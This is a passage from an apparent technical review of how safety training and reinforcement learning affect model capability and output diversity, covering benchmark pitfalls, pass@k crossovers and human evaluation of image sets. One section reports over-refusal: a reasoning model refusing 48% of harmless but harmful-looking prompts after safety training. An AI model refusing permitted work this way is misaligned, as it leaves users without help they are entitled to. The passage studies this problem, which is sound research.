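Something similar happened with *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method meant to make reasoning models safer without the tax. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the mean over five benchmarks fell only from 65.50 to 64.82, but the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, fell from 39.76 to 33.73. Small gains on other benchmarks offset less than half of that loss, and averaging divided the rest by five. The method also trains on maths and code problems, so the results don't isolate the effect of safety training.

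A plain mean also gives every benchmark the same weight, however few problems it has. One of the five, AIME24, has only 30 problems, taken from a 2024 school mathematics competition. One more correct answer there would have raised the mean by 0.67 points and removed nearly all of the measured tax.

Sun, Liu and colleagues define the tax slightly differently, as the fall in performance or zero, whichever is larger. Under this definition, random variation can look like a loss of capability. If training changes nothing but the measured difference varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, the tax still averages 0.4 points.

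A single index that combines safety and capability can hide a large loss of capability. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on safety data with SFT and DPO. The model's combined index rose by 19.74, although its IFEval score fell from 67.28 to 43.25. Its MMLU score fell only slightly, from 71.07 to 69.00. The team warns against drawing conclusions from the index alone.

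### The safety tax on reasoning models

The largest losses in these studies occur in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The main test in *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used s1.1-32B, a version of Qwen-32B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to reason. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. They used two datasets: DirectRefusal, in which a short, fixed thought precedes each refusal, and SafeChain, in which the reasoning is long. GPQA consists of multiple-choice science questions at PhD level, and MATH500 consists of 500 maths problems.

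| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Mean | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model much more likely to answer harmful questions. DirectRefusal almost stopped this, but it left the model worse at reasoning than Qwen-32B-Instruct, which had no reasoning training. SafeChain reduced the model's reasoning ability much less, but it was also much less effective at stopping the model from answering harmful questions.

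Huang and colleagues conclude that safety and reasoning seem to trade off unavoidably when developers train for them one after the other, but their own results are less regular. SafeChain cut the GPQA score of another reasoning model, LIMO32B, from 49.49 to 41.41 without making it any safer (29.5% of its answers were harmful before, 30.5% after). DirectRefusal may also have taught the models to think briefly about everything, including maths. If so, prompting them to reason for longer might recover part of the score.

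Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, show that the same refusals can cost far less. They also trained on DirectRefusal but compared ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and adds a small correction:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

Here B has r columns, A has r rows and α is a fixed scaling factor. With r = 1, training a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

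One study tested three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on maths, science and code. Ordinary fine-tuning made the models safer but worse at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level. Scores fell slightly in a few cases, such as the 14-billion-parameter model on code, and the smallest model made some gains. The proposed explanation is that learning to refuse requires changing the weights in only a few directions, while ordinary fine-tuning changes them in many and disrupts reasoning.

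This is good evidence that a model can learn to refuse without a large tax. However, the safety tests used plain harmful requests, not attempts to trick the model, and LoRA lost its advantage when Xue and Mirzasoleiman applied it to an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues' results with Llama also show that LoRA doesn't always help. After SFT and DPO, the model's IFEval score was 16.82 with LoRA and 43.25 with ordinary fine-tuning.

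An older remedy is merging, which averages the weights of the models from before and after training. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues carried out the first comprehensive study of the alignment tax. They found that RLHF reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and that merging was the best of the remedies they tried. But merging can undo part of the alignment. In Sun, Zhang and colleagues' tests, it raised Llama's IFEval score from 43.25 to 62.11 but lowered its safety score on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, from 99.87 to 83.29.

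### When a refusal counts as a wrong answer

Most benchmarks give a refusal no credit. If a model would get 80% of the questions right but refuses a random 10% of them, its score drops to 72%, although it could have answered as well as before.

Safety training can make a model refuse far more harmless prompts. Sun, Liu and colleagues tested a reasoning model on harmless prompts that look like harmful ones. It refused 5% of them before safety training and 48% afterwards. Adding harmless prompts to the training data brought the refusal rate down to 22%. Few competition maths problems look harmful, so refusals probably explain little of the loss on AIME24. They could explain much more of any loss on questions about medicine, chemistry or law.

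An unnecessary refusal is still a loss for the user, but developers would fix it differently from a loss of knowledge. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) therefore report false refusals separately from factual accuracy. Evaluators can also compute accuracy over answered questions only, but this overstates the accuracy of a model that refuses mainly hard questions, so they need to report the refusal rate too.

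### Formats that favour one model

Scoring software often looks for an answer in a fixed place, such as the last number in the text. If an aligned model ends with a friendly remark that contains another number, the software marks a correct solution wrong.

A score below the level of guessing may mean that many replies weren't counted as valid answers. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. In Sun, Zhang and colleagues' tests, Llama scored 10.27% after SFT and DPO with LoRA. It probably refused many of the questions or answered them in a format the software didn't recognise.

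How a benchmark elicits answers may also explain part of the pattern in the first table. For the multiple-choice tests, Kim, Lian and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to the listed options, so it could not refuse or use an unexpected format. For the other three benchmarks, it had to write its answers. Scores fell by an average of 7.4 points on the written tests and 2.3 on the multiple-choice tests. But written answers also require more steps, so the larger drop could equally be a real loss of capability.

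The prompt can favour either the aligned model or the base model. Aligned models have trained on a chat template, the set of markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, and base models often haven't. Base models often need a few-shot prompt, which shows several solved examples before the question, because they continue text and the examples show what kind of continuation the evaluator wants.

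| Prompt | Base model | Aligned model | Apparent tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in plain text | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Question alone, in the chat template | 30% | 66% | −36 points |
| Each model's better prompt | 60% | 66% | −6 points |

The last row is the fairest comparison of what the models can do, if the evaluator chooses the prompts using a separate set of questions. The first row still matters to someone who already uses few-shot prompts and is thinking of switching models.

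Differences in evaluation set-up can change a score by more than the alignment tax does. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 80.55 on IFEval in Kim, Lian and colleagues' tests and 67.28 in Sun, Zhang and colleagues', before either team had trained it further. Askell and colleagues had the same problem with Lambada in 2021. Subtracting a new model's score from a baseline published elsewhere can therefore make a tax appear where there is none, or hide a real one.

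The format can also produce a false gain. When a judge compares two whole answers, a model can win more often because its style is more pleasing. Janiak and colleagues suspect the win rates in earlier work partly reflected style or conciseness rather than accuracy. A higher win rate after alignment is therefore weak evidence that the model has kept its knowledge.

### Leaked questions, ceilings and floors

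A benchmark is contaminated if its questions were in the training data. Suppose a base model has memorised the answers to 20% of the questions and can solve half of the others, which gives it a score of 60%. If alignment disrupts the memorised answers but leaves the model's skill intact, the score falls to 50%, although the model has lost only memorised text. Leaked questions in the alignment data, by contrast, raise the score without adding any skill. Evaluators can check for both effects by using questions written after the training data was collected, or by changing the numbers in old ones.

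A loss looks small on a benchmark where the model's score is nearly perfect. SafeChain lowered the MATH500 score of s1.1-32B from 91.60 to 87.40, a drop of 4.2 points, but the share of wrong answers rose by half, from 8.4% to 12.6%. If nearly all the questions are easy, a model can lose much of its ability on hard problems with little change in its score.

Very hard benchmarks have the opposite problem. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 22.90% on GPQA before Sun, Zhang and colleagues' safety training, no better than guessing, and 26.94% after SFT and DPO. The model had shown no knowledge of science on the benchmark before this training, so the change in score shows little about whether it lost any.

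### Knowing when an answer may be wrong

Benchmarks that count correct answers seldom test whether a user can tell which answers to trust. One common method is to ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. Semantic entropy measures this disagreement. An evaluator groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups' shares. For ten answers, it ranges from zero, when all have the same meaning, to log 10 (about 2.30), when each has a different meaning.

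*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) argues that alignment can stop entropy from separating a model's correct answers from its errors. Liu drew ten answers to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA and grouped them by similarity. All ten fell into one group for 40% of the questions when similarity was measured by shared pairs of letters, and for 79% when it was measured with embeddings. For those questions, the entropy is zero whether the answers are right or wrong.

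To test whether alignment was responsible, Liu compared the base and aligned versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 of the questions, using the letter-pair method. The share of questions with a single group was 1.0% for the base model and 28.5% for the aligned one. Aligned models from other families lost much less, with shares of 5.5% for a small Llama model, 1.0% for Mistral-7B and 0.5% for Tülu 3.

Short answers also inflate the share of questions whose answers all fall into a single group. In a test on 50 questions, this share fell from 32% to 8% when Liu raised the maximum length from 40 tokens to 200. The figures based on embeddings are even less certain. Two embedding networks both put the answers to most questions in a single group, but their counts of groups per question were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.03). One of the robustness checks also contradicts the method as described. Liu merges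 answers whose similarity reaches a threshold, so raising the threshold should leave fewer questions with a single group. Instead, the reported share rises from 28% to 55% as the threshold goes from 0.3 to 0.5.

It is also unclear how useful the warning was before alignment. The base model's ten answers to a question fell into an average of 9.26 different groups, so its entropy was close to the maximum on most questions, and the warning appeared too often to help much. Comparing how well entropy predicts errors in each version of the model would settle the question.

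Liu found that a different signal, the model's entropy per token while it writes a single answer, still predicted errors to some extent. On the questions with a single group, token entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. On GSM8K the figure was 72%, and answering only the half of the questions with the lowest token entropy raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. Answer length predicted errors on GSM8K even better.

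### Image models and removed concepts

For an image model, the closest equivalent to a capability benchmark is a test of prompt-following, such as GenEval. Alignment can improve prompt-following, as the scores of DDSPO and related methods show. False losses are possible here too, because GenEval relies on object-detection software. If training moves the model towards a painterly style, the software may miss a bicycle that a person would recognise.

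Developers sometimes train a model to lose an ability, such as producing nudity, a living artist's style or a particular person's face. This intended loss doesn't count towards the alignment tax, which is the loss of other concepts the developers wanted to keep. Closely related concepts are most at risk because the model represents them similarly, so a change to one easily alters the others.

To measure what a model loses when developers remove a concept, an evaluator needs separate prompts for that concept, related concepts and unrelated ones. For example, if developers remove one painter's style, they can check how often the model produces what the prompt describes for that painter, for similar painters and for unrelated subjects.

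| Prompts | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| The removed painter's style | 95% | 5% |
| Other painters of the same school | 90% | 60% |
| Everyday objects and scenes | 92% | 91% |

The collateral damage is the 30-point drop for the other painters. A general benchmark of everyday scenes would show a loss of one point, and an average over all three rows would mostly reflect the intended change. The result also depends on which concepts the evaluator counts as related, so it is best to choose these concepts before training and include those users request most.

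## Is what disappears from the outputs also gone from the model?

A model that answers every request for a poem with rhyming couplets may still be able to write free verse. If it does when asked, it has lost variety only in its default outputs, the ones it produces when the prompt leaves the choice open. If no prompt produces free verse, however many times it is tried, the model has lost the ability to write it. Losing variety only in the default outputs can matter just as much to users, because someone who takes the first answer never sees the alternatives.

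Showing that a model still has an ability is easier than showing that it has lost it. One good free-verse poem proves that the model can still write free verse, but a hundred failed attempts don't prove that it can't, because a different prompt might work.

### Counting successes over many tries

For maths and code, researchers usually look for surviving abilities by sampling many answers to each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try,

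pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. The evaluator doesn't know p, so they draw n answers, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. The standard estimate for one problem is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If one answer in 10 is correct, half of the 252 possible groups of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 0.50. Putting the observed success rate of 0.1 into the first formula would give 0.41. That shortcut comes out too low on average, whereas the standard estimate is unbiased, which means that it is right on average.

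Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves each with probability 0.1. The aligned model solves one with probability 0.9 and never solves the other.

| Tries per problem (k) | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

An ordinary benchmark average, which uses one try per problem, would show only the aligned model's large gain. With seven or more tries per problem, the base model scores higher, because the aligned model no longer solves one of the problems at all.

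### When base models overtake

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. For maths, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions of the same models. The trained models did better with a single try, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a benchmark that includes many physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points with 128 tries. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

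The team also looked for solutions that RL might have added. On AIME24, the trained model solved almost no problems that the base model couldn't also solve. For two of the AIME24 problems, the trained model's solutions were about as probable under the base model as the base model's own more typical solutions. They conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions easier to sample without teaching new ones. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions stayed ahead of its base model throughout.

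Lower randomness doesn't fully explain the gap. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it still fell behind.

### Lucky guesses

Guessing also raises pass@k when k is large. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. The untrained model reached a pass@k of 1 with 8,192 tries per problem, but picking among the 30 values at random would succeed 98.7% of the time with 128 tries.

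Their alternative, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its tries. In the two-problem example, the base model's Cover@0.05 is 1 and its Cover@0.2 is 0, while the aligned model scores 0.5 on both. Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights

k · (1 − τ)^(k − 1)

At k = 64, the average τ under these weights is about 0.015, so pass@64 mostly reflects whether a model can solve a problem even rarely.

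The team trained an instruction-tuned Qwen model with several RL methods and tested it on five kinds of maths problem that differed from the training problems. Before RL, the model solved 14.9% of the test problems in at least a fifth of its attempts and 1.1% in at least four fifths. After training with GRPO, one of the RL methods, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%. The model became more reliable, but these figures don't show whether it lost anything it could do before, because a threshold that excludes lucky guesses also excludes valid solutions that the model finds only rarely.

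Another way to exclude guesses is to check the reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, count a try as a success only if both the final answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with an RL-trained version, using an 8-billion-parameter model to judge each solution several times. The trained model stayed ahead on AIME24 and AIME25 for every k up to 1,024. AIME25 is the better test because its problems appeared after the base model's training data was collected. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

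Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked solutions by hand. For 25 grade-school problems that a base model solved on fewer than 5% of tries, they found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24. On AIME24 they found one for five of six such problems, after setting aside an ambiguous case. So base models solve some hard problems by valid reasoning, but the sample is too small to show how much of the gap at large k comes from guesses. Wen and colleagues checked far more solutions, but they relied on an AI judge that may penalize a base model's untidy writing.

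### Which crossovers are real?

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) questions whether the curves cross as often as the plots suggest. The estimates for different values of k come from the same answers, so their errors are correlated, and separate error bars can't show that two curves cross. Yang instead compares both models on the same problems and computes a 95% confidence band for the whole curve of differences. Yang counts a crossover as supported only if the band is entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k.

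Nine public RL-trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had studied, rarely met this standard under commonly used limits on answer length. The curves for those four all visibly crossed, at between 25 and 74 tries, but only one crossover had statistical support, and it lost that support after a correction for the number of tests.

The limit on answer length can also create or hide a crossover, because truncated answers count as wrong. At 8,000 tokens, the limit cut off 30.6% of one model's answers before RL and 12.2% afterwards. On the same 1,000 problems, the curves did not cross at 8,000 tokens, crossed without statistical support at 16,000, and crossed with statistical support at 32,000.

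Yang then tested four models on 1,060 competition problems that one of the models had not been trained on, with a limit of 32,000 tokens and 128 tries per problem. The table shows the change after RL in percentage points.

| Model after RL | Change at k = 1 | Change at k = 128 | Supported crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
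| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) cites an argument by ProRL's developers that long RL training expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of the base model. On these problems, however, ProRL fell behind its base model. The AceReason result shows that RL doesn't always cause a loss within 128 tries. The starting models had already learned to reason from a stronger model's outputs, so the table measures only what RL changed after that.

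### Problems that become almost unsolvable

ProRL's net loss is small, but success rates on individual problems changed more. Before RL, the model solved each of two AIME24 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. Afterwards it solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. If the success rate on the second problem had stayed the same, the chance of 128 failures in a row would be less than one in a million.

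In total, ProRL failed on every try at 33 problems that the earlier model had solved at least once, and it solved 11 that the earlier model never had. Some of the 33 losses are due to bad luck. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 128 goes unsolved in 128 tries 37% of the time, even if the model hasn't changed. But luck should produce gains as often as losses, so an excess of 22 losses is evidence of a real loss. Yang also reports that the crossover disappears when the 33 problems are removed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because those are the problems on which the trained model did worst.

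In an earlier test of ProRL with a shorter limit, 22 problems went from solved to unsolved. With more sampling, the model solved 9 of them again, but the other 13 still had no correct answer after 4,352 tries each. On most tries at such problems, the model gave the same wrong answer.

For nine problems that had stayed unsolved, Yang also tried to help the model by starting its answer with part of a correct solution from the model before RL.

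| Length of the correct opening | Share of tries that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Up to 128 tokens | 0% |
| 512 tokens | 0.7% |
| 2,048 tokens | 2.3% |
| 4,096 tokens | 17.2% |

A bad first step therefore can't fully explain the failures, but the failures don't prove that the knowledge is gone. On one problem, a trained model wrote down the subtle step that the correct answer requires, then returned to its usual wrong answer, which it gave on 125 of 128 tries. The few successes with long openings are also hard to interpret, because a 4,096-token opening can contain nearly the whole solution.

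To compare training methods, Yang trained versions of one small maths model with GRPO and another version with SFT on written solutions. In 256 tries per problem, the original model gave an average of 18.2 different final answers, compared with 4.0 to 4.4 for the GRPO versions and 8.6 for the SFT version. Yang then tested all of them on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 tries each. The GRPO versions fell behind the original model at around 200 tries, but at 4,096 tries they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the original, a gap within the margin of error. The SFT version solved 24 more than the original.

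GRPO removed about three quarters of the distinct answers, but the net share of problems that became unsolvable was at most 0.6%. Each problem presumably has one correct final answer, so nearly all the answers that disappeared were wrong.

Even 4,096 tries can't establish that a success rate is zero. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that the set of unsolved problems barely shrinks once the sample is large enough. The remaining problems could be impossible for the model, or their success rates could be tiny. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 usually goes unsolved in 256 tries, as does one with a rate of 1 in 100,000. With 4,096 tries, the chance of at least one success is 98% for the first problem and 4% for the second.

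Pass@k also can't detect the loss of one correct method if another survives. A model that has lost the ability to write geometric proofs but can still write algebraic ones can keep a perfect score. To detect such a loss, an evaluator can count only a particular kind of output as a success, such as a geometric proof or a poem in free verse.

### Asking for several answers at once

For creative writing, changing the request can recover more variety than repeating it. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025; published in 2026 by the machine-learning conference ICML) replaces a request such as "tell me a joke about coffee" with a request for five jokes and their probabilities. For poems, stories and jokes, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time. The team drew 30 outputs for each of 100 prompts per task and measured diversity by mean pairwise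 distance.

Verbalized Sampling was also tested on successive checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The base model's poems had a diversity of 45.4%. After DPO, diversity was 10.8% with ordinary requests (24% of the base model's value) and about 30% with Verbalized Sampling (67%). The model could therefore still produce most of the diversity that had disappeared from its ordinary outputs.

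Zhang and colleagues' theory of the cause fits this result. They argue that people prefer familiar text even when the alternatives are just as good. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, the raters tended to find the answer that was more probable under a base model more helpful. If this bias adds α · log p(y) to the reward, where p is the base model, the optimum from the first section becomes

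q\*(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r(y) / β )

where r is now the reward without the bias. In the four-output example, A and B have equal rewards, and their ratio stayed at 4 to 3. With α equal to β, it becomes 16 to 9. Rare outputs become rarer but never impossible, so a different prompt may bring them back.

Asking for several answers at once may matter more than asking for their probabilities. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people rated the variety of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4. The average was 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain list of jokes and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. For poems the probabilities helped more, with averages of 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers. When GPT-4o gave 100 answers to simple questions with many correct answers, the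 plain request covered 92.8% of the correct answers. Adding probabilities to the same prompt lowered this to 87.2%.

A list also differs from repeated sampling because the model conditions each item on the earlier ones, so it can avoid repeating them. A varied list is fine for someone who wants five different jokes, but it doesn't show that the aligned model has kept the base model's distribution, because quite different sets of poems can have similar mean distances. To check that, an evaluator would need to measure recall against the base model's poems.

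A little evidence suggests that information about the original distribution survives. When asked to name a US state, models tend to repeat a few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities, the average probabilities over ten runs closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text (a KL divergence of 0.12). But the model could also have learned, as an ordinary fact about the world, which states people mention most.

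Other changes to the prompt or the sampling help less. Karouzos and colleagues found that skipping Olmo 3's reasoning step mostly failed to restore diversity. Yun, An and colleagues report in *The Price of Format* that the markers in a chat template themselves make a model's answers more alike, even at a high temperature. An evaluator who tests only one template could therefore mistake an effect of the format for forgetting.

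### Variety on request in image models

An image model that makes glossy photographs by default may still paint in a Cubist style when the prompt names it. Chen, Hu and colleagues built a benchmark called DivGenBench to test this in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025; published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026). DivGenBench has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of variety.

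| Prompts specify | Score | How the score works |
|---|---|---|
| A person's age, ethnicity, gender and features | Identity Divergence Score (lower is better) | Average similarity between the embeddings of generated faces |
| One of 27 styles of painting | Artistic Style Coverage | Image Retrieval Score of the generated images against real paintings, divided by the score of other real paintings |
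| Two to five objects of one type | Spatial Dispersion Index | How little the objects' positions overlap between images from the same prompt |
| Brightness, contrast or colour saturation | Photographic Variance Score | Sum of the standard deviations of these three properties across images |

The team tested FLUX.1 Dev, an open image model, before and after training it to score well on HPS-v2.1, a version of the preference network HPSv2. It compared four training methods. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO adapt GRPO to image models, and SRPO is another RL method. The fourth, the team's own D2-Align, first learns a correction for the reward network's bias towards glossy images and then trains the image model on the corrected reward.

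| Model | Style | Tone | Layout | Identity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before alignment | 0.179 | 0.408 | 0.563 | 0.280 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.044 | 0.168 | 0.389 | 0.391 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.130 | 0.259 | 0.488 | 0.348 |
| SRPO | 0.234 | 0.352 | 0.580 | 0.259 |
| D2-Align | 0.253 | 0.412 | 0.636 | 0.251 |

FLUX lost 75% of its style coverage under Flow-GRPO even though the prompts named the styles, so the loss extends beyond its default outputs. The loss depends heavily on the reward. When Chen, Hu and colleagues added a second reward for matching the prompt, style coverage was 0.133 and the identity score was 0.276, slightly better than before alignment.

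SRPO did better than FLUX on three of the four scores, and D2-Align did better on all four, so alignment doesn't have to reduce variety on request. But these two methods trained the image model for 20 steps, while DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO trained it for 300. A step doesn't change the model by the same amount in every method, but the shorter training may explain part of the difference.

The layout score measures default diversity rather than variety on request, because it compares images from the same prompt, and its prompts specify how many objects to show but not where to put them. The other scores compare images from different prompts but never check whether an image matches its own prompt. A model that painted Baroque scenes when asked for Cubism, and Cubist scenes when asked for Baroque, would lose nothing in style coverage. A stricter test would count how often each style, feature or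 tone appears when requested. Even a model that failed this test might succeed with a more detailed prompt.

### Brief retraining

When prompts fail to bring back an ability, researchers can try a small amount of further training. If the ability returns after only a few examples, the model may have kept most of what it needs. Skobelev and colleagues brought the diversity of four small models' survey answers close to human levels by training them on about 3,000 human answers. The narrowing was therefore easy to reverse, but because the training data contained the missing answers, the result doesn't show that the models had stored them.

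Putting examples in the prompt raises the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Exploring Precision and Recall*, examples increased the recall of instruction-tuned models, though it stayed below that of pre-trained models. The extra variety could have come from the examples rather than from what the models had retained.

A better test leaves the missing kind of output out of the training examples. Suppose an aligned model writes only rhyming poems, even when the prompt asks for free verse. An evaluator could train it briefly on varied short stories and then ask for free verse again. If free verse returns, the stories can't have taught it, so the model must have kept the ability. If it doesn't return, the evaluator could train both the aligned model and a model that never learned to write free verse on examples of it. If the aligned model learned faster, that would suggest it had kept part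 of the ability.

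## What can human studies show that automatic scores cannot?

Human studies can show whether people notice a loss of diversity and which differences between outputs matter to them. Most studies of aligned models can't do this, because they ask people to compare one output with another. To judge diversity, raters need to see several outputs from each model and know which kind of variety to look for.

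### Why a preference study can miss a collapse

In a typical preference study, raters see one output from each model and choose the better one. Let w(y) be the chance that output y beats a random output from the base model. The win rate of an aligned model q is then

win rate = sum over outputs of q(y) · w(y)

This is a weighted average of w(y), so it doesn't reward variety. A model that has collapsed onto the most popular output, the one with the highest w(y), gets the best possible result.

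Suppose 55% of users like photographs and 45% like watercolours. The base model produces each style half the time, while the aligned model produces only photographs. When both images are photographs, users pick at random. Users who like photographs then choose the aligned model's image 75% of the time and the other users choose it 25% of the time, so the aligned model wins 52.5% of comparisons. But if each user could see eight images from each model, more than 99% of users would find at least one image in the style they like from the base model, and only 55% would from the aligned model.

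Human evaluation of image models has mostly focused on single images. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 37 papers, 20 of which used human raters. Of those 20, 18 assessed overall quality and 14 assessed how well images matched their prompts.

### Asking people to compare sets

Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough study of image sets, *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*. They first checked whether people could judge which of two sets was more diverse in a given attribute. For this they used sets with known answers, covering ten pairs of a subject and an attribute. For flowers and colour, one set showed roses in eight colours, another showed eight kinds of red flower, and a third showed eight kinds of flower in eight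 colours. The first and third are equally diverse in colour, and both are more diverse in colour than the second. Raters saw two sets side by side and could answer "left", "right", "equally diverse" or "unable to answer".

When the question didn't name an attribute, raters gave the expected answer in 30.0% of cases for sets of four images and 26.7% for sets of eight, about as often as they would have by guessing. Naming the attribute raised these figures to 82.5% and 53.3%. For sets of eight, accuracy rose further, to 77.9%, when raters first had to count how many different colours (or materials, or backgrounds) each set contained.

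The question "Which set is more diverse?" is too vague, so the low figures don't mean that people are blind to diversity. A rater who counts any visible variation would call the roses and the red flowers equally diverse, and would rank the set that varies in both ways above the roses. Both answers count as wrong if the question is about colour but raters aren't told so. That rater would get only one of the three kinds of comparison right, which is close to the observed accuracy.

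The known answers weren't perfect either. In one set of chairs meant to show many materials, every rater counted only three or four. Separate prompts for materials such as metal, iron and aluminium had produced chairs that looked much the same.

### Comparing five image models

The main study used 86 pairs of a subject and an attribute, such as apples and colour. A language model proposed the pairs, and the researchers removed ambiguous ones. Each of five image models made 20 images per prompt, which the researchers combined at random into ten sets of eight. Raters compared every pair of models, with five raters per comparison. The researchers collected 24,591 annotations, including those from pilot runs, from 20 people. The full design would produce 43,000, so some comparisons must have had fewer raters or fewer sets.

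To check whether raters agreed, the team computed Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. If two raters disagree 10% of the time and would disagree 50% of the time by chance, alpha is 0.8. Alpha was above 0.8 for every pair of models, which is high. But raters can agree and still be wrong about what a model was asked to produce, as with the chairs.

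The team then reduced the ratings to one winner per subject by taking the most common answer. This avoids treating overlapping sets of the same 20 images as independent evidence. A binomial test compares the number of subjects each model won with the even split expected if the models were equally diverse. If 80 subjects had a winner, for example, a model would need to win at least 50 for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

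No model was significantly more diverse than Imagen 3 or Flux 1.1. Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 were not significantly more diverse than any other model, and DALL-E 3 was significantly more diverse than only Imagen 2.5. Imagen 3 and Imagen 2.5 had the same average score for following prompts (0.959), so scoring single images this way would not have shown their difference in diversity.

None of these comparisons was between a base model and its aligned version, but the same procedure would work for one. It would miss some losses, though. Raters count two colours whether a set has seven red apples and one green or four of each, although the effective number of colours is 1.46 in the first case and 2 in the second. Sets of eight are also too small to show the loss of rare outputs, and a study that asks only about colour can't show that every apple now sits on the same wooden table.

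### How well the Vendi score matches people

Albuquerque and colleagues used the human answers to test the Vendi score, the effective number computed from pairwise similarities. They left out comparisons where raters saw no difference, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With the best embedding, the score matched the raters' choice in about 65% of comparisons. The match rate was about 80% in the quarter of comparisons where the raters' counts differed by more than four. The paper's closing discussion mentions only the 80%, but a user who wants to detect a moderate loss should expect a rate closer to 65%.

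The score was worse at identifying sets that people considered equally diverse. Its AUC for this task was below 0.6 with every embedding, where guessing gives 0.5. Some embeddings accept a question along with the image, but asking about the relevant attribute was not consistently better than asking "Where is the Eiffel Tower?"

Even so, the Vendi score never reversed a significant human result in the rankings of whole models. Errors on single comparisons partly cancel out over 86 subjects, so a score can be good enough to rank models but still unreliable for judging one prompt.

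### Perfect correlations from small studies

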